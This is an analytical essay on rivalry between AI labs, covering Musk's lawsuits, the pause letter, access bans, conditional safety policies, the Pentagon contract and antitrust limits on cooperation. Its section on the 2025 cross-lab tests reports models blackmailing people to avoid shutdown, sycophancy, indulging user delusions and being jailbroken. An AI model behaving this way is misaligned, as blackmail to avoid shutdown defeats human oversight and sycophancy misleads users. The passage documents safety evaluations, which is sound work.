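Trade-secret suits concern particular files and employees, but other open actions against rivals have been aimed at broader matters, such as a competitor's corporate structure, its freedom to train bigger models or its access to another lab's products. The people behind these actions have often given public-spirited reasons, which the rivals have usually called a cover for self-interest.

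Both can be right. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers in the American South supported the same bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In AI, one person can play both parts, since a leader who thinks a competitor is dangerous also gains if it falls behind. Four questions help to show how much of a demand safety alone would explain:

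- Would it cost the proposer as much as it costs the rival?
- Would better safety work by the rival satisfy the proposer?
- Did the proposer disclose what it stood to gain?
- Does the proposer make the same demand when it would lose by it?

These questions are about motive. A selfish demand can still be good policy.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He withdrew the case that June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court in August, when his own AI company, xAI, was 17 months old. In November he asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from restructuring, which the judge refused in March 2025. OpenAI (2025) said in its counterclaims that spring that the order would also have halted large parts of its business.

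In January 2026 Musk asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). By the trial, the figure was as high as $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

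Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's own charity rather than to him, which is some evidence that he meant what he said about the mission. But the other remedies could have been worth more to him than the damages. OpenAI said that investors in its latest funding rounds could avoid some commitments, or take their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its structure. An order to reverse the restructuring would have put that money at risk and removed OpenAI's two top executives, while xAI carried on as a for-profit company under Musk's control.

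Musk's suit would have bound only OpenAI, but it is not quite fair to object to that, because he was accusing its leaders of breaking a promise, and a court can enforce a promise only against those who made it. A stronger objection is that better safety work would not have ended the case. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned safety, but he sought remedies involving ownership, money and personnel, and the judge ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

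People with no competing lab shared some of Musk's complaints. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told the court that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. California's attorney general, whose office supervises charities, declined to join the suit that month.

OpenAI countersued Musk for unfair competition and for interfering with its relationships with investors and customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions*. Altman later testified that he wished Musk would stop acting out of "jealousy" and stop "trying to beat us down as he started a competitor" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

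The litigation probably did not slow OpenAI's research much. OpenAI said it had to divert money and attention to its defense, but it completed its restructuring in October 2025 and was worth $852 billion when the trial ended, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The suit may have had more influence on the form of the restructuring. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. State attorneys general were also pressuring OpenAI, so the change cannot be credited to Musk alone.

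### The $97 billion bid

On February 10, 2025, while the judge was still considering the emergency order, Musk's lawyer gave OpenAI's board an offer from a group of investors, including xAI, to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. The board unanimously rejected it four days later.

OpenAI called the bid a sham. In its counterclaims, it said the letter contained no evidence of financing and the investors had not examined the business. It said one investor, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and had suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. It also said the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel. These are an opponent's allegations, though Baron made his remarks in public.

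The bid could also have served the charity, because an outside offer makes it harder to underpay a charity for its assets. OpenAI was planning to give its nonprofit a stake in the new company in exchange for its existing interest, on terms that OpenAI's own board would have approved. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan, which is consistent both with wanting to protect the charity and with wanting to keep a competitor short of capital.

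xAI's part in the bid is harder to defend as a safety measure. If the board had accepted, OpenAI's assets would have gone to a group led by a competitor's owner, who had founded OpenAI partly to prevent one man from controlling AGI. Someone who distrusted Altman but had no wish for control could have proposed independent trustees.

### A verdict about timing

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

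The jurors answered only questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explained. Neither they nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a binding promise or unjustly enriched themselves, and nobody had asked them to rule on why Musk sued. Both sides nevertheless read more into the result. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had without question stolen a charity, and that the only question was when.

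The finding is weak evidence about Musk's motive. It implies that he knew, or should have known, about the conduct more than three years before he sued. Someone mainly worried about the charity had reason to act sooner, but Musk waited until OpenAI led the industry and he had a competing company. His side replied that OpenAI abandoned its commitments after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023.

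Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A week after the verdict his lawyers were preparing the appeal, and also a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, as Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported. Neither looks easy. Gonzalez Rogers said that there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. On competition, she said one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry," according to MLex. (xAI's appeal in the trade-secret case is separate. OpenAI wants xAI to pay $1 million in legal fees for that case, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported.)

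Another of Musk's cases is due before a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, in March 2027. In 2025 two of his companies accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the chatbot market, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). The complaint concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and OpenAI asked the court for access to the terms because they might undermine the case against it (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). A company selling a rival chatbot could have brought this suit whatever its owner thought of Altman, so ordinary competition can explain some of the litigation.

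### The 2023 pause letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signers asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Musk, who had donated to the institute for years, signed 13 days after registering xAI, which he did not announce until July.

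OpenAI argued in its counterclaims that the pause would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else caught up, "most notably Musk." For example, suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of capability, the follower's scores 70, and both labs gain 5 points a month. If no lab may train a model that scores above 100 for six months, only the leader has to stop, and the follower catches up by the end of the pause.

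Even a ban on all training can favor whoever is behind. A new company spends its first months hiring people and buying chips, which a pause in training does not interrupt. According to OpenAI, Musk was doing both in the months before he announced xAI. The leading lab's researchers may also be easier to recruit when they cannot run their experiments.

The leader can still sell the best model on the market during the pause, with no danger that anyone will release a better one. It can also design its next model and start a larger training run the day the pause ends, which would restore part of its lead. If the lead shrinks permanently, the race model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts a more dangerous race afterward. But that model doesn't account for the letter's main purpose, which was to give labs and outside experts time to agree on safety protocols and have independent auditors check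 them.

Musk stood to gain less from a six-month pause than OpenAI suggested. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and it was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A pause would have left xAI closer to OpenAI but still behind. It also might not have slowed OpenAI much, because Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

Many signers, including the prominent AI academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had no lab to promote, which shows that someone could want the pause for safety reasons alone. Musk's signature is weaker evidence of that motive because he kept quiet about his new company. No major lab paused. xAI complied with the proposed limit that year without giving anything up, since Grok-1 fell below the letter's threshold. When Musk announced xAI, he said he would pause superintelligence development if he could,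 but that a pause did not seem realistic.

Musk's later support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, is better evidence that he was sincere because the bill, unlike the pause, would have placed a real obligation on him. It would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. When Musk endorsed it in August 2024, xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters and could expect the bill to cover its own models. He may still have expected it to burden OpenAI more than xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

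### Closing a model to competitors

A lab can also act against a rival by refusing to serve it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its rule. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal testing software to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and responses to dangerous requests. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

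Anthropic gave a commercial reason and did not claim to be protecting the public. It had also given a commercial reason two months earlier, when it restricted access for Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Neither episode is good evidence that Anthropic acted out of distrust of Altman, because most companies would hesitate to supply a direct competitor with their best tool.

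A ban like this could still damage safety if it stopped labs from testing one another's models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that August, the two labs published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models before the cut-off. Commercially hostile labs can therefore cooperate on safety, at least when the work is narrow and reveals few secrets.

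Access bans can also make a rival more self-sufficient. In January 2026, xAI staff lost access to Claude through the coding tool Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that they would be less productive for a while, but that the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding products.

The dispute over distillation is more serious. A developer distills a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which gives it some of the same abilities for far less than they cost to develop. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American labs also use distillation. At the OpenAI trial in April, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok. Musk first said that this was general practice among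 AI companies, then answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes or no.

Anthropic argues that a distilled copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This is a real safety concern, though a competitor could partly address it by adding its own safeguards. But the labs' terms ban even competitors that do so from training on their models' outputs, so the rule also protects revenue. The labs are in a weak position to object on principle, since they trained their own models on books, articles and websites mostly without permission.

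Whatever the motive, stopping distillation keeps followers from closing the gap cheaply, the opposite of the pause letter's threshold's effect on the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. That benefit could disappear if the leader used its lead to earn more instead, or if losing access made followers more hostile.

### Public attacks and political money

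Lab leaders also compete for goodwill from customers and governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that OpenAI had turned to advertising early and might need the revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic, unlike a company in "some death race" with a large rival, did not have to make money from a vast number of free users. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, called Amodei's comments elitist. He said that people trying to move up from "the second tier" often say provocative things to get attention, according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*.

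Lehane's explanation does not account for Amodei's warnings about AI in general, though it may fit a remark about advertising. Amodei wrote privately to OpenAI's executives about an arms race in 2017, when he had no company of his own. Distrust between lab leaders is also selective. On the same trip to Davos, Amodei and Hassabis praised each other on stage as researchers who lead their companies.

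Both sides of the argument have since begun spending on elections. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants light national regulation instead of separate state laws. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

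The two donors are not quite comparable, because Brockman gave his own money and Anthropic gave company funds. The groups they funded were fighting over rules that would apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, not campaigning against a lab. The spending could therefore harm a rival only if the rules burdened one lab more than another.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made that accusation in October 2025, writing that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and hurting startups. The economic reasoning is sound in general. If complying with a law costs every company $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.05% of its revenue, while a startup with $10 million loses half. An established company might therefore welcome an expensive rule if it would ruin newcomers.

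Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for startups. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, applies its main requirements only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the same example, the smallest company subject to them would lose 1% of its revenue. The law mostly requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it does not create a license that officials could deny to new companies.

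This is a better answer to the complaint about startups than to a complaint from another large lab. Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so the law required little new work from it, while a competitor without such a policy had to write one. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Anthropic can answer that it had been doing this work voluntarily and that the law only removed the advantage of companies that had not. Both descriptions are accurate, and either aim would produce the same law. The case that Anthropic is sincere would be stronger if it also supported rules that forced it to change its own plans.

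A simple theory of regulatory capture does not explain OpenAI's record. In May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly in the lead, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. That autumn, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Licensing deserved that suspicion much more than disclosure does. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous. If he had wanted licensing mainly to keep out newcomers, he would have had more reason to want it as the number of competitors grew.

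The accusers have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth tens of billions of dollars. They may still be right about the effects of state laws, just as Anthropic may be right about the dangers of AI despite its own interest.

Amodei's demand for limits on chip sales to China is much less even-handed than his support for SB 53. At Davos he compared letting Nvidia sell its processors there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Such limits slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Anthropic nothing directly. He objects to what an authoritarian government might do with AI that works, so better safety testing in China would not satisfy him. He says so openly, and Anthropic has given up its own Chinese customers, so his distrust of China's intentions looks sincere, though it also looks good for Anthropic's business.

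Sacks later proposed a harsher test, daring the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. A lab that did so would show that it was willing to give something up for what it demands. Refusing would not prove a lab insincere, because a developer that expects its rivals to keep racing, as in the middle range of the SAFE/UNSAFE game, can honestly want a rule for everyone and still decline to follow it alone.

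## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are reluctant to take some precautions alone, and their safety policies make those precautions depend on what competitors do. A lab that distrusts its competitors has more reason to expect that it will need this exception.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Zilis urged Musk to slow Hassabis down. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

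No other major lab has promised as much. If OpenAI kept its word, it and the other lab would stop competing, and neither would have to cut safety to beat the other. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a project qualified. Less than seven months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had written that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They could hardly have counted Hassabis's lab as value-aligned, however careful its engineers were. The promise could therefore cover a rival whose competence OpenAI had doubted, if that rival proved careful, but not one whose intentions OpenAI distrusted.

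The trigger is also hard to apply when labs are only months apart. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and puts its own chance at 65%. OpenAI expects to get there first, so it keeps competing. A rival that had made the same promise and was equally optimistic about itself would keep competing too. The Charter makes such a close race likely, because it also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities."

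OpenAI still pointed to the promise five years later. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise alongside the cap on investors' returns as a way of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, set out five principles for OpenAI but left out the promise to stand aside for a rival. It said instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

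Altman did not say that the new principles ended the pledge, although Euronews (2026) reported them that way. He did not mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June, though he promised in the same post to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed. Euronews also quoted a personal blog post from that month, in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things." He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. Anyone who accepts this view of AGI has a reason to drop the Charter's promise, because helping the leading project finish would give that project this power.

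### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

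The second version, dated April 15, 2025, has an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area." It would first have to "rigorously confirm" what had happened, and it could make the change only if:

- it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
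- it publicly acknowledged the change
- it kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shared information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception and quoted the one-sentence version in OpenAI's announcement. The full conditions are stricter than that version, and the third is explicitly meant to avoid a race to the bottom. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

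A less noticed passage could have a similar effect with fewer conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that advises on whether a model is safe to release, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments." A rival's careless release could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement.

This version of the framework was still the basis of OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026. In May, OpenAI wrote that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with Critical cybersecurity ability. OpenAI has also said it will revise the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to document its safety reasoning before continuing any frontier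 training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

OpenAI has recently been stricter than it would have to be under the exception. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It acted after early evidence about Astra's abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI did not make any of these steps conditional on other labs doing the same.

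### Anthropic's retreat from stopping alone

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic could substantially loosen the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

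In October 2024 Anthropic added a much more ordinary exception. If another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted its similar exception six months later and noted in the same document that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated policy. Amodei considers such imitation a race to the top, but labs can copy each other's exceptions as well as their precautions.

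On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the world could end up less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

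TIME also reported that Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would consider stopping only if it was ahead, which is close to the reverse of the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop if someone else was ahead. A leader can pause for as long as its lead lasts without being overtaken, so Anthropic's promise is less demanding, and the company may be more likely to keep it.

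Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from Anthropic's plans for itself, which makes it clearer what Anthropic will do regardless of others. But someone who joined in 2023 because of the promise to pause has lost the practice that attracted them, and Amodei's theory of hiring depends on such practices being dependable. The weaker promise did not rule out restraint, however, since Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

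In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set a broader condition, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It wrote that some protections do much less good unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them, so it offered the protocols as recommendations to the industry. OpenAI's exception applies after a specific release by a rival, whereas Google DeepMind could decline to adopt its protocols just because other developers lack similar ones. Semafor noted in February 2026 that Hassabis and Amodei had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

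These policies now have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain any material change. But developers write their own frameworks, so a company that includes an exception for careless rivals can use it without violating that requirement.

### When an exception helps and when it spreads

The case for these exceptions is strongest when a rival would be reckless whatever other labs did. If a careful lab loses customers and income because of its strict safeguards, the reckless lab may build the most powerful models, and the careful lab's sacrifice will have protected nobody.

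The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can show when this reasoning works, although they did not apply it to safety promises. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. It can either keep full precautions whatever happens or cut them just enough to stay in front. One possible rival is reckless by nature and always has a safety level of 0.2. Another has an enmity of 0.8 toward the leader and cuts its safety only as far as it must to win. The approximate risks of disaster are:

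| Rival | Leader keeps full precautions | Leader cuts them to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Always reckless | 80% | 40% |
| Cuts only as far as it must | 40% | 50% |

A leader that keeps full precautions loses to either rival. Losing to the reckless one is very dangerous, and the leader can prevent it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. But the second rival can beat a fully careful leader while keeping its own safety near 0.6. To stay ahead of this rival, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.5, which makes the outcome worse than losing. The difference is extreme when the labs are equally capable. The second rival can then keep almost all of its precautions and still beat a fully careful lab, whereas two flexible labs would drop all of theirs.

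This result comes from a simple model and depends on how much the labs dislike losing to each other. If the second rival's enmity is between 0.4 and about 0.67, a flexible leader gives the lower risk against it too. But the example shows why a leader's opinion of a rival matters. A leader who thinks a competitor is reckless by character will want the freedom to cut safeguards. If the competitor was only responding to pressure, cutting safeguards can create the danger the leader feared.

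OpenAI's first condition, that its change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, rests on a separate argument about misuse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% if no model helps, 5% if one does, and 5.2% if two do. Once a careless rival has released a helpful model, a second lab that drops its safeguards raises that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, which it might reasonably call insignificant.

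The same argument can also be used against restoring safeguards. Once both models are unsafe, either lab would reduce the risk only from 5.2% to 5% by restoring its safeguards alone. Each can therefore say that its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing, though together the labs could bring the risk back to 1%. The lab that first released an unsafe model could cite the second lab's weakened model as its excuse for not improving. OpenAI's third condition limits how far it may weaken its safeguards by requiring it to stay safer than the other developer. But if several labs have the same exception, that limit only requires them to be safer than the most careless lab.

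The argument is also much weaker for accidents. If two labs each run an independent 5% risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75%, almost double. Even if a rival had already lost control of a model, a second uncontrolled model could still do harm. OpenAI's first condition should therefore rarely permit weaker safeguards against loss of control, even though its exception covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

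### The Pentagon contract

In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic kept limits on the use of Claude even though they cost it business. It had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates.

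In a public statement on February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He also said that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI, because the government could buy records of people's movements and web browsing and use a model to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The next day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

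OpenAI denied that it had undercut Anthropic. Altman said the Pentagon had accepted bans on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans remain responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said that existing law, its own safety systems, cloud-only deployment and the involvement of its cleared engineers would together enforce the limits. It said these safeguards gave stronger protection than Anthropic's earlier contract. Altman also opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. A few days later he admitted that the deal had been rushed and looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit wording against surveillance of Americans.

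Amodei did not believe Altman. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater," and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). He later apologized for the memo's tone. Anthropic sued over the label.

If OpenAI's limits are as strong in practice as Anthropic's, the Pentagon changed suppliers without getting a less restricted model, and the standard survived. If they are weaker, the Pentagon got what Anthropic had refused by turning to a competitor. The disagreement is about whether current law is a sufficient limit. Amodei mainly objected that it is not, and OpenAI later added wording on surveillance, which suggests that he was at least partly right about its first version.

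The military did not stop using Claude as soon as Anthropic lost the contract. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that an American targeting system incorporating Claude helped choose targets in Iran during the dispute. Anthropic's two limits did not prohibit that use if people made the final decisions, so the company was willing to do a great deal of military work, and keeping even these narrow limits was expensive.

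Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the others would give in, which could work only if the companies did not know each other's positions. The same problem of trust appears in the formal models, where holding back makes sense only for a lab that expects the others to do so too. Altman and Amodei had said publicly that they wanted much the same limits, but Amodei thought Altman was lying, so Altman's support gave him little reassurance.

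### The Frontier Model Forum and the 2025 tests

The labs have cooperated more successfully on technical matters. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry group, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) found very few public details of how this sharing works, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has made any model safer. His list of members does not include Musk's company.

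Bloomberg reported in April 2026, about a month after Amodei's memo leaked, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese companies distilling their models. This use of the Forum serves the labs' commercial interests as well as safety. Labs whose leaders distrust each other can evidently still work together against competitors they all want to stop.

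The closest direct cooperation took place in June and July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each gave the other special access with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic mainly tested how the models behaved in long simulated conversations and tasks. It found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing too readily with users. Models sometimes went along with users' apparent delusions. In contrived situations, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail people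 to avoid being shut down.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into answering forbidden requests. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers.

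These results are more credible than a company's tests of its own products, especially where a lab reported that its competitor did better. They are hard to turn into a ranking because each lab chose its own tests and knew its own models best. All the models in the 2025 exercise were already available to the public, although Goldman writes that the labs had tested each other's models before release. The tests could help the labs improve later models, but they could not stop a dangerous release. To make that possible, a lab would have to give access to an unfinished model, either to its rival, which requires much more trust, or to an independent party such as an embedded evaluator.

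The exercise also required little agreement between leaders. Amodei gave his interview about insincere leaders in July 2025, around the time his staff were testing OpenAI's models. Neither company had to delay anything or believe the other's stated motives, since each could run the tests and see the results for itself.

### What competition law allows

Labs also worry that cooperation might be illegal. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of investigation may discourage useful cooperation. He reviews four possible antitrust problems: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

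The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead lists several forms of cooperation and their benefits for safety. The last column of the table below applies these legal principles to some of them.

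| Cooperation | Possible benefit | Possible legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds dangers that one lab would miss | Could expose unreleased products |
| Sharing incidents and safety methods | Stops labs repeating mistakes | Could reveal prices, costs or release dates |
| Sharing computing power for safety work | Helps labs that lack resources | Could reveal or coordinate capacity |
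| Setting common technical standards | Raises the minimum level of safety | Could shut out new companies |
| Pausing together when a model proves dangerous | Gives time to investigate | Limits what the labs produce |

The first two are relatively easy to make lawful. Labs can share only what safety requires and use an intermediary to remove commercial details. A joint pause is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products, however good the reason. In *Coordinated pausing*, which Felstead cites, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop certain work and notify the others, who would stop related work until adequate precautions were in place.

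Safety concerns may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow companies to defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Labs that said competition was making AI unsafe would face a similar objection. They could answer that their pause was narrow and temporary, and applied only to products that had failed a safety test, which looks more like a product standard than a cartel. No court has yet decided whether safety can justify such an agreement between AI labs.

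If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to refuse any Pentagon contract without their limits on use, the government might have called it an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The labs would have been seeking limits on use rather than more money, which might have protected them, but that would have been a risky argument to make against the government that enforces antitrust law.

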